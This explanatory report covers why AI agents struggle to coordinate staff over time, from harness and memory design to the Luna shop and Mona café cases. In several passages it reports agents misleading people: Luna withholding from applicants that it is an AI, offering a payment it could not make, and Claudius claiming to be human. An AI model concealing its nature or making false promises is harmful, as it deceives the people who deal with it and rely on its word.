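# Why AI agents struggle to coordinate people over time: staffing, scheduling and communication

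## What does coordinating people involve, and how does an AI agent attempt it?

Coordinating people at work means getting suitable people to the right place at the right time and making sure they know what they need to know. Staffing means choosing who works for a business, including how many people, with which skills and on what contracts. Scheduling assigns those people to particular hours. It produces a roster, which records who works which shift, and aims for coverage, which means having enough suitable people present for every period that needs them. Sustained coordination consists of the messages, reminders, swaps and small decisions that keep the roster accurate and make sure people follow it for as long as the business runs.

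By 2026 some shops and cafés had given the job of coordinating staff to an AI agent, a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, and reading the results. One such agent hired two full-time workers for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved major theorems. But agents in charge of staff have lost track of who was due to work and of what they had promised, even though finding someone to open a shop looks easy by comparison.

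### Drawing up a roster and keeping it true

Personnel planning researchers distinguish rostering from rerostering. *Robust personnel rostering* (Doneda, Smet and colleagues, 2024), a study of nurses' schedules, describes rostering as assigning shifts from scratch several weeks before the period begins, so that employees know their hours in advance. Rerostering repairs an existing roster after someone turns out to be absent.

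A planner drawing up a staff roster knows the rules in advance: how many people each shift needs and with what skills, how much rest must separate two shifts, how many days in a row a person may work, and who has asked for which day off. Satisfying them all can still take a long time. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) estimates that a monthly roster for 14 staff at a Japanese water utility took 12 to 18 hours by hand and 2 to 3 hours with an optimisation program. The manual process was slow because changing one assignment could break another requirement.

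Repairing a roster differs from making one because people have already arranged their lives around it. Last-minute changes can badly disrupt those lives and lower engagement and productivity, so Doneda and colleagues assign a cost to each kind of repair. The cheapest is to call in someone on a reserve shift, a paid on-call duty. Moving a worker to another shift, or calling in someone who has the day off, costs more. If no employee can come, their model assumes that the hospital can hire outside staff at many times the normal wage. Earlier research that they cite found that the unpredictability of on-call duty harms people whether or not they are called in. A shop with four employees is unlikely to keep anybody in reserve, so it has to start with the options that staff dislike most, which are changing someone's shift or calling them in on a day off.

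Rosters need repairs often, even in a small business. In Belgium in 2022, short-term absence took 3.43% of working time on average, and 4.67% of working days in January. At the average rate, a shop that fills two shifts a day would lose about one shift a fortnight. Rosters also go out of date for reasons other than illness. Two workers swap a shift and mention it afterwards, or forget to. Someone asks for leave at the end of a message about a broken till. Someone else doesn't reply, which may mean yes, no or that they haven't seen the message. Once a manager approves leave, it becomes a commitment, something promised to or by a person that must be remembered and acted on later, and it has to reach the roster before the week in question. A roster can obey every rule about rest and working hours and still be wrong, because the person listed for Tuesday morning believes a colleague is taking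 the shift.

### The parts of a long-running agent

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives text and produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. Software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. For a shop manager, the tools might include an inbox, a text-messaging service, a phone line, a calendar and the sales records.

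Training sets the model's parameters, and a day in the shop does not ordinarily change them. Anything the model takes into account about Tuesday's shift must therefore be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at one time. Standing instructions, tool descriptions, recent messages and tool results all share that space, and the model's recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full window and continues in a new one that starts from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. A worker's passing remark about a dentist's appointment could be lost this way.

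The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosted service for long tasks, which separates the harness from the session, a log to which the software only adds events, and from the sandbox, a computing environment where the model can run code and edit files. Because the log is kept outside the harness, a new harness can replace one that crashes by fetching the log and resuming from the last event. The log can hold every message from the past month, but the model sees only the part that the harness has fetched into its context window. An agent may therefore schedule a worker during requested leave because the request is in the log but not in the context window.

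A memory store is a set of records outside the context window that the agent must look up to use. Often it is just a folder of text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one agent system with dated files of raw daily notes and a shorter file of lasting knowledge, to which the agent periodically adds the important entries. Anthropic's service offers a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes between them; *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls this "dreaming". Reorganising helps only with information that was recorded, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic uses "memory" there to mean only knowledge kept from one session to the next, which excludes changes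 to the model's parameters, facts picked up within a single conversation, and compaction.

The remaining part, the wake-up cycle, has no close equivalent in a human manager. A model does nothing between calls and starts again only when a timer or an event, such as an incoming message, triggers it. Bau Lab describes "heartbeats", periodic calls in which the agent checks email, looks at calendars or contacts someone unprompted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on 435 works, distinguishes agents that run continuously, on a schedule or when something triggers a session. The survey defines an agent as "always on" if stored records from earlier sessions shape what it does now, however little of the day it runs.

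| Part | What it holds for a shop | What happens to it between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General knowledge and skills | Stays the same and gains nothing from the shop |
| Context window | Instructions, latest messages, tool results | Disappears unless the harness reloads or summarises it |
| Harness | The loop, the tools, the timers | Can restart from stored records |
| Session log | Every message and action | Persists, but the model sees only what the harness fetches |
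| Memory store | Notes on keys, leave, preferences | Persists, with any errors and omissions |
| Outside effects | Messages sent, orders placed, shifts promised | Persist whatever the agent's own records contain |

The last row covers what Ding and colleagues call external commitments, which are consequences an agent no longer fully controls once it has acted. For example, a worker who has read "you're off on Friday" will stay home that day even if the message was never saved to the agent's memory store.

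Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long-running agent's work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Each engineer therefore depends on the handover from the one before.

### A sick call at 7:10

Suppose an agent manages the staff of a shop that is open from 10:00 to 18:00. On Tuesday the roster has Ana alone from 10:00 to 14:00 and Chloe alone from 14:00 to 18:00. Ben has the week off, which the agent approved by email a month ago. Dev started last week and doesn't have a key yet. At 7:10 that morning Ana texts, "So sorry, fever all night, can't make it today."

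1. The agent has to notice. If incoming texts start it, it runs at 7:10. If the harness uses only a timer that fires every three hours from 6:00, the agent reads the text at 9:00 and has an hour left. It must also recognise what the text is, since Ana names no shift: a phone number has to lead to an employee, and "today" to the 10:00 opening.

2. It has to look things up. The roster shows that Ana was to open by herself, so her absence leaves the shop with no coverage at all. It also seems to show three other people free at ten. Ben's leave is in an old email thread, and the fact about Dev's key is in a note, or perhaps nobody wrote it down. An agent that consults the roster alone may spend its first half hour on someone who is abroad, or send someone who cannot unlock the door.

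3. It has to ask. At 7:15 the agent texts Chloe to see whether she can start at ten, and then it stops running. Chloe is asleep. A reply would start the agent again, but silence starts nothing, so before stopping it must set a timer, for 7:45 say, and leave a note of what it is waiting for and what to try next. Without that timer the shop can stay shut even though every action up to 7:15 was correct.

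4. It has to decide. Chloe picks up the phone at 8:20. She can come at ten but must leave at three to collect her son. That solves the morning and opens a gap from 15:00 to 18:00. Dev could fill it, if Dev is free and Chloe hands over her key, or the shop could close early. An agent without the authority to make such changes must put the question to the owner, which means another message and another wait.

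5. It has to record. The roster should now show Ana off sick, Chloe from 10:00 to 15:00 and Dev from 15:00 to 18:00, with a note about the key. If the new plan exists only in a message thread, a later run may load the old roster, on which Chloe works until six and Dev does not appear. The morning goes well, and at three the shop closes for want of a person the agent no longer expects to need.

6. It has to confirm. Chloe has said that she *could* come, and nobody has yet told her that she should. The agent must send the go-ahead and get an answer, settle the afternoon with Dev, and tell Ana that someone has her shift. It is trying to establish common ground, the things that the parties to a joint task know and know that the others know. Shortly before ten it should check that Chloe has arrived. If she is at home waiting for a definite yes, the door stays locked.

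A human manager might spend fifteen minutes on all this. The agent does it in half a dozen separate runs, each starting from whatever the harness puts in the context window. Any of several errors (a slow timer, an unread email, a missing reminder, a go-ahead never sent) could leave the shop closed at ten o'clock, and the log is needed to tell which one occurred. Whether the shop loses the morning's business also depends on the agent's human backstop, the people who notice and repair its mistakes or carry out its decisions. For example, Chloe might turn up without waiting to hear.

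### How the work differs from a coding task

Agents that write software also run for a long time and have to hand over between sessions. Anthropic describes coding agents that produced full applications over sessions of several hours, passing context on through structured files. This works well partly because much of what matters to a program is already in files. The agent can open the code, run it and read the error. In the shop, different people hold the facts. Only Chloe knows whether she can work at ten. The agent can't look it up, and her answer may be "should be fine". Dev may not realise that the missing key matters to anyone. The agent has to find out who knows what, ask in a way that gets an answer, and judge how far to rely on it.

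The shop also changes while the agent is idle. A code repository that only one agent works on usually looks the same after a night's pause. Between two runs of a staffing agent, a worker can fall ill, two others can agree to swap shifts, and another can misunderstand a message. Ding and colleagues name two failures that follow when an agent relies on its list of open tasks. In "false continuity", the agent treats a task as open after someone has completed or cancelled it. With a stale commitment, it resumes an obligation although the conditions behind it have changed. For instance, it calls Dev in for the afternoon after Ana has written that she feels better and will come at three. They add that most research on agent memory tests whether an agent remembers a task, and seldom whether it keeps the task up to date. The difference from software is one of degree, since large programming teams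 also edit each other's work all day, but their tools show every change, while staff who swap shifts in the car park leave no such record.

An agent coordinating people also has to meet deadlines, and it often can't undo a mistake after one has passed. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness*, a summary of Anthropic's advice on coding agents, describes version control, the system that keeps every earlier state of the code, as the agent's "undo mechanism". When a change breaks something, one command restores the last working version, so a coding agent can try things and fail. An agent that schedules staff can't get back a morning when the shop was shut, and cancelling a shift doesn't refund someone who has already paid a babysitter. Some damage can be compensated for. Ding and colleagues discuss a system that borrows from databases the idea of following a failed step with others that offset it, and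 a manager does something similar by apologising and paying for the wasted trip. The harm also depends on when the agent catches the error. A forgotten reminder takes one more phone call to fix at 8:00, but by 9:55 the shop has probably lost the morning's sales.

Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The sick call is very short by this measure, at fifteen minutes of work. But that work is spread over nearly three hours, and it depends on an email from a month ago and a key that nobody has cut for Dev yet.

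## What happened when an AI managed a shop's staff?

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, the San Francisco shop mentioned earlier, which sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, the research start-up that built Luna, puts agents in charge of real businesses to find out how the agents fail. It had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent named Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared in a second phase with a newer model and better tools, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, though Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. At Andon Market, Luna had to manage employees as well as stock.

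### The set-up

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an AI agent, a corporate credit card, internet access and the job of opening a physical store, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which cites Business Insider. Luna had $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month. That comes to $270,000 over the lease, so the $100,000 could not cover the rent without sales. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop opened on 10 April 2026, although Pirate Wires (2026) says 1 April.

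Luna watches the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email, phone and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for the shop's website 13 days after the opening, lists Luna's other tools, including the bank account, purchasing, inventory and sales data. In the post, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, including changes to employees' schedules, and to make most of them without human input. When a tool breaks or Luna is unsure about strategy, it asks "the Board", evidently its name for the people at Andon Labs. The week of the post, it had reported to them a broken checkout tool that it could not repair itself.

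Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company said that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It would overrule Luna only if a decision was illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, citing TIME magazine.

Sources disagree about which model Luna runs on. In August 2026 The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows the words "Claude Fable 5.2" on the shop's tablet. Andon Labs probably opened the shop with Luna on Sonnet 4.6 and moved it to newer Anthropic models as they came out. If so, the spring scheduling errors and the summer dismissal came from different models.

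### Hiring

TechStory reports that Luna set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, wrote the job descriptions, screened the applications and interviewed people by phone in a synthetic voice. Luna made some applicants an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It rejected computer science and physics students who had applied out of curiosity about working for an AI, because they had no retail experience. Metodo Viral calls this too rigid, since enthusiasm might have made up for inexperience. But a new shop with a handful of staff has good reason to want people who have opened and closed a shop before.

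Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and this is harder to defend. According to The Next Web, Luna explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. This explanation shows that the omission was deliberate. Customers found out at once from a welcome sign, which Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* quotes as "First AI run store!!!", but an applicant who didn't ask could finish the interview without knowing that an AI would be setting their hours.

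Luna also negotiated pay. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary that relays Andon Labs' figures, reports that the company's agents paid above the market rate and paid even more when people asked. Those figures combine Luna with Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm.

Pirate Wires counts three hires by the summer, not two, and interviewed one who had worked there part-time from the start. Either way, the shop had very few workers to call on. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the store lead, Felix Johnson, greeting customers, restocking shelves and making the place feel human. Luna could do none of that from a tablet, so the shop had to close when no worker was there to cover a shift.

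### Days with nobody on shift

The first gap in the roster came on the opening weekend. The Next Web reports that Luna lost the roster the day after the opening, then emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. Metodo Viral also gives that date, a Saturday, while TechStory says it happened on opening day. Saturday has better support because The Next Web's account is the most careful of the three, but none of them is first-hand. Petersson found the timing ironic because the shop had never needed an attentive manager more.

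The accounts also differ on what went wrong, though customers would have found the door locked in either case. The Next Web says that Luna lost an existing roster. Metodo Viral says that Luna failed to organise the shifts in time, then quickly made several attempts to fix the problem. The agent may have failed to find a record it had already made or, if there was no roster, never finished the planning.

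Luna's emailing everyone was a crude fix, but it worked, and one worker agreed to come in. The email was quick to send, and with so few staff there was hardly a better list of people to ask. But a group email leaves each person to guess whether a colleague will answer first, and because Andon Market had nobody on a reserve shift, this one asked people to give up a day off.

Luna then left a longer gap, scheduling no employees for three days, and apologised to the staff in messages afterwards. A single missed step can explain one empty day, but three in a row suggest that the agent never compared the roster with the opening hours in that time. That check takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of anyone's private plans.

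Luna also caused closures by approving time off. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article from the technology outlet The Decoder, reports that Luna and Mona together received 26 requests for time off and approved them all. LobsterBlog adds that seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. The Hustle also reports that Luna granted days off when this meant closing the shop.

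These closures differ from the lost roster because Luna had the relevant request in front of it. Approving leave takes one message and pleases the person who asked, while finding cover takes several messages to people who may refuse. A human manager would normally look for cover before answering, or at least reply that the answer depends on a colleague. Closing is sometimes the right choice, such as when the only available worker has a family emergency. But a manager who weighed each case would probably still refuse or postpone a few of the 26 requests, particularly those that arrived the day before.

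The same readiness to agree may have put Andon Labs in breach of labour law. An employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna approved it. LobsterBlog calls this a violation of California law, The Hustle writes that Luna "nearly broke labor laws", and TechFeed describes a possible violation. TechFeed's version is the most precise. California can require extra pay when someone works seven days in a row, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would be liable. Either way, Luna approved the schedule without checking a limit on consecutive days, which is one of the most common rules in rostering programs.

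Luna later wrote of the approval, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." This describes the error well but is weaker evidence of its cause, because a language model asked about a past mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such decision by an AI manager as far as the company knew. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), a report in TIME, presented it as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The details show that Luna did almost nothing as a manager for a long time.

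Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Only six shifts began on time, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and the lateness was unexcused, the handbook required a written warning by then.

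On one of those days the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The roster was correct, but the effect on customers was the same as if nobody had been scheduled for that hour. TechFeed also reports that the employee had bought snacks for personal use on the company card, ignored follow-up instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals. The policy called for a warning after three within 30 days, so if any three of the recorded ones fell within that period, incomplete records cannot explain why Luna didn't act. The commentator Alex Goryachev similarly argues that Luna had the policy, the shift records and the authority to act on them, and that nothing in the arrangement stopped it.

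Sources disagree about whether Luna warned the employee. The Next Web reports escalating warnings and extra training over several months, but no action under the employment contract. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) also reports repeated warnings before the recommendation to dismiss. Goryachev writes that each late arrival passed without a warning, and LobsterBlog says Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 cases of lateness. The figure of 27 comes from an earlier instalment of Andon Labs' research and, according to TechFeed, covers both the shop and the Stockholm café. That instalment may have covered a period before the warnings began. By the time Andon Labs reviewed the case, there had been several formal conversations with the employee and at least one written warning, so Luna did warn the employee at some point, although for a long time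 its talks about lateness had no consequences.

Andon Labs explained that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. It must still have been in the memory store, because Luna found it as soon as someone told it to look, but it was no longer reaching the context window when Luna dealt with a late arrival. Each message about a delayed bus then looked like a single small matter for which "no worries" was a reasonable reply.

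The company eventually asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna found the handbook. TechFeed reports that it first proposed only a verbal caution, while LobsterBlog reports a formal warning. After a researcher pointed out that there had already been formal conversations, including a written warning, Luna reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

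Luna had just reread a rule about escalating penalties, but it proposed a verbal caution, which was a step below one the employee had already been through. Luna had found the rule again in the handbook, but not the employee's disciplinary history, and a manager needs both to know which penalty comes next.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, accepted it and carried it out. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which in practice meant a human had to do it. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and rejected the idea that the case showed an AI being harsher on workers.

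It is debatable how far the decision was Luna's. Luna wrote the policy, assembled the case and chose dismissal over a milder option on its list. But Andon Labs decided that the matter needed attention, told Luna where to look, asked a leading question and corrected Luna's first proposal. LobsterBlog claims that the manager at Andon Labs made clear that they wanted Luna to dismiss the employee. The prompts quoted in The Star are leading but do not go that far. Andon Labs openly acknowledged its part, writing "we had to remind her to act". It had also promised to intervene only against illegal or unethical decisions, and tolerating a late employee is neither. In effect, the company did part of Luna's job by noticing, when Luna had not, that a string of small incidents had become a problem.

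Andon Labs then replayed the scenario with seven AI models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. After a reader guessed that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, the company tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample, since a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three. The replays also test only what a model recommends once someone has raised the question, whereas the trouble in the shop was that nobody raised it for weeks.

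### Replacing the employee

Luna then had to fill the vacancy. TechFeed's account of the search shows the same pattern, although this time Luna had no handbook to lose.

One candidate's application contained several warning signs, including a long list of short jobs. Luna treated this as broad experience and recommended hiring the person. Andon Labs gave the same application to the models in 21 replays, and all 21 recommended hiring. When the company reminded the models of how the dismissed employee had behaved, in 18 of the 21 replays they advised checking references before making an offer.

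So the models had the information that a careful employer checks references, and most of them applied it once they were given recent experience, but not for long. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and afterwards again recommended hiring them, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. The matter was settled only when Andon Labs required at least one reference to be confirmed before any hire. Luna could not confirm one, so the candidate did not get the job.

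A human manager who is short of staff might well make the same compromise. A candidate who has worked a trial shift has provided some evidence, and former employers often don't answer the phone. But a manager who decides to do without references has weighed the risk and can defend the choice. Oddly, Luna instead let the check drop when it became difficult, although it had been treated as necessary in most of the replays. This continued until a human made the check a rule that Luna could not skip.

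In Andon Market's post from April, Luna wrote that it could technically fire people but wouldn't do so lightly, and that if performance became an issue it would "work with them first". Its later conduct was largely consistent with that promise, as it gave the employee warnings and training. Luna didn't say in the post when it would stop working with someone, and in practice that ended when Andon Labs asked.

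### What customers and outsiders ran into

John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something from the shop in June. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. An employee was present but could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorized the staff to take money. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other, some messages went unanswered, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

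The roster was in order that day. The shop had a worker present and two customers ready to pay, but it could not make a sale because Luna had kept for itself a task it could do only while running. Many human managers let staff handle the till in their absence to avoid this problem. Delegating is even more important when the manager is an agent that can go offline without warning, and Luna or Andon Labs could have delegated the task with one instruction.

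When Luna looked for a painter for the storefront, it picked one based in Afghanistan, perhaps because of an alphabetical menu of locations on the review site Yelp. It also made at least one offer to an employee that it could not honour. LobsterBlog reports that Luna proposed to send a worker money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. The Hustle describes a similar offer as a loan.

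### The workers' side

Luna's employees have spoken fairly kindly of it. One told Pirate Wires in August, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity." The Hustle sums up the view of employees and Andon Labs as "kind, but sometimes dumb." Luna forgives lateness, grants time off and raises pay when asked. A manager who always agrees to a day off is valuable to someone with a second job or a family, and plenty of human managers in retail do much worse.

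The leniency was also bad for the other staff, because employees cannot rely on a colleague who is late for most shifts for a handover. The man who spoke to Pirate Wires described the dismissed worker as unreliable and very strange to work with, and the dismissal had not unsettled him. He was more worried that Luna was failing to run the store profitably.

His account comes from one conversation in the shop, with someone whose pay Andon Labs guarantees whatever Luna does. A worker whose rent depended on the shop's survival might find it less relaxing to have a non-entity in charge. Praise for a manager's flexibility and complaints about its absence can also describe the same behaviour. A manager that approves every request helps an employee who wants Friday off, but not one who needs to know who is opening on Saturday.

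### The money, and the latest report

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote that revenue was growing. Growth is easy to achieve in a shop's first two weeks, and it doesn't show whether the shop was covering its costs. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Andon Labs told The Next Web that it had never expected a profit.

Two published figures for the shop's losses cannot both be right. The Hustle reported that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, which would leave about $38,000 of the original budget. LobsterBlog reported a balance of $61,186 after five months, a loss of $38,814. The loss in each report is close to the balance in the other, so someone has probably mistaken the amount left for the amount lost. LobsterBlog's balance is more believable because it is exact to the dollar. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of that balance, it accounts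 for nearly the whole loss, and sales roughly covered everything else Luna charged to the account. If Andon Labs pays the wages separately, the shop's real loss is much larger.

Some of the waste had nothing to do with staffing. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It spent $700 on prints of its own art, had mugs misprinted and often reordered products that did not sell. Scheduling errors also waste money, because rent is due even when the shop is shut. At $7,500 a month, three days without staff waste about $750 in rent, in addition to any lost sales.

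Later reporters were less impressed. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, and admitted that his coverage of the dismissal helped with that marketing. The local news site SFGate visited in September, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized its findings as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". Barmann's suspicion matters because most of what is known about Luna's record comes from Andon Labs, which built it, although the company has also published much that reflects badly on Luna.

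The shop was still open when KQED's reporters talked to Luna and its human employees for a podcast released on 2 December 2026. Their photograph of the counter shows a tablet with the name of the new model and an unlabelled green button that reads "$26,247.21". If that is the bank balance, the shop had lost about another $35,000 since August, but the number could be something else.

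## Did the same failures appear in other workplaces and at events?

In mid-April 2026, within days of Luna's first weekend in San Francisco, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under a second agent, Mona. The café is the closest case to a repeat of Andon Market, with the same company, a similar job and an equally small staff, but a different model. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, version 3.1 Pro according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Andon Labs gave Mona brief instructions to try to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, which carries an Associated Press report.

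### Opening the café

Mona did its best work before the café had customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which draws on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Mona read the lease and turned it into a prioritized list of tasks. The list included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by a deadline. Mona then arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread.

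Mona's first application for outdoor seating was poor. It applied through a police website and included a sketch of the seating, although it had never seen the street outside. The police returned the application for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected that this took up the time of officials who had never agreed to be part of an experiment. The episode also suggests why paperwork suits an agent. An official replies with what is wrong, which prompts the agent to act again, whereas nobody prompts a manager who has forgotten to order tomorrow's bread.

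Hiring mostly went well too. Fortune reports that the agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all by itself. Luna had kept quiet about being an AI, but the first line of Mona's advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring, according to *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, a Nextgov/FCW columnist's account of a visit in June. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs, and Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. Grzelczak told the news agency AFP that he first took the advertisement, which appeared on 1 April, for a joke, but got the job after a 30-minute interview (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*).

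Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports, citing an update by Andon Labs, that Mona also invited some applicants to in-person interviews, which it could not attend. Mona may have done this because most of the interview invitations in a language model's training text presumably come from people who can meet candidates in person. Grzelczak dressed up for his own interview, which was on Zoom, but heard only a voice.

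Mona set the pay, and Grzelczak calls it good. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told AFP that the company would have stepped in if the salary had been bad, so the baristas' pay never depended entirely on Mona's judgment.

Some readers doubted that Mona had done any of this. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that a human could have posted an advertisement written by a model, collected the applications and asked the model which applicant to hire, in which case no AI would be managing the café. Grzelczak's description of the interview is evidence against this, but only for one step in the process. The evidence for most of the other steps comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in making its agent look independent.

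### Two baristas and a manager that works all night

Mona manages Grzelczak and a second barista over Slack, and it messages them at all hours of the night. Grzelczak told AFP that Mona did not respect his right to disconnect from work at all. Software can easily hold a message until morning, and a manager with a roster knows when each barista is working. Andon Labs' post, as commenters quoted it on Hacker News, nevertheless treats the midnight messages as a natural result of an agent working around the clock. Messaging at night can also backfire, because a barista who silences his phone to sleep will miss an important message, such as a change to when he has to open.

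Grzelczak also said that Mona did not remember his holiday requests. This matters in a café with two baristas, because when one is on holiday, the other has to cover every shift or the café closes. Mona, like Luna, had approved every request for time off that Andon Labs counted. Together, the two reports suggest that Mona readily approves requests and may later have no memory of them. That can be worse for a worker than a refusal, since he may already have booked a flight.

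Another complaint was that Mona asked the baristas to buy supplies on their way to work with their personal credit cards, which Grzelczak said happened regularly. Even if Andon Labs paid them back, the baristas were lending money to their employer, probably to make up for orders that Mona had placed late or not at all. A company card like the one at Luna's shop would have avoided this.

In the clearest breakdown in communication, Mona booked an event for 150 people and failed to tell the staff, Nextgov/FCW reports. The customer had every reason to think the café was preparing, but the two baristas who would have to serve 150 guests in a café with a few tables knew nothing about the event. One message would have been enough, and Mona sent them plenty of messages about other things. It apparently did not identify who else needed to know about the booking.

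Even so, Grzelczak told Euronews that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss". In *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026), he describes a communicative manager that lets him voice his opinions and add his own items to the menu, and he calls the job nicer than those at other cafés where he had worked. His complaints to AFP appeared at about the same time. A Swedish local paper also quoted him as saying, in a Hacker News commenter's translation, "Without me here, it would have been difficult for Mona." He seems to have liked how Mona treated him while often having to make up for its lapses, much as Luna's employees did.

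### Missed orders and repeated orders

A café has to order its bread before the bakery's daily cut-off. On some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the cut-off, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, according to PYMNTS, and then placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

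The purchasing mistake became a staffing mistake because nobody was due to work at that hour, and Mona chose the delivery without working out who would open the door. Nextgov/FCW describes what may be the same delivery, at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no code, no key and nowhere to leave the boxes.

Mona had time to order bread, since it was messaging staff at midnight, but nothing prompted it to order at the right time. A bakery doesn't chase a café for an order it hasn't placed, so without a timer the cut-off passes. Mona did meet the deadline for the deposit, which it had put on a list at the start. A single large payment is also easier to keep track of than a small daily order.

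Mona also made the opposite mistake. It placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the surplus on a shelf in view of customers and named it the wall of shame. Hanna Petersson blames the repeat orders on the model's limited context window.

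After a mistake, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison thinks that such experiments should keep a human operator in the loop for any outgoing action that affects other people. A commenter on Hacker News replied that private suppliers can bill a difficult customer for the trouble or stop serving them. Andon Labs rejects Willison's premise because, in Business Today's (2026) summary, it believes human oversight of each step will not work at scale, so the real question is how to align systems that run things on their own. Willison's rule would have stopped many of the emails and perhaps the gloves. It would not have helped with the sandwiches, because the agent never placed an order for anyone to approve.

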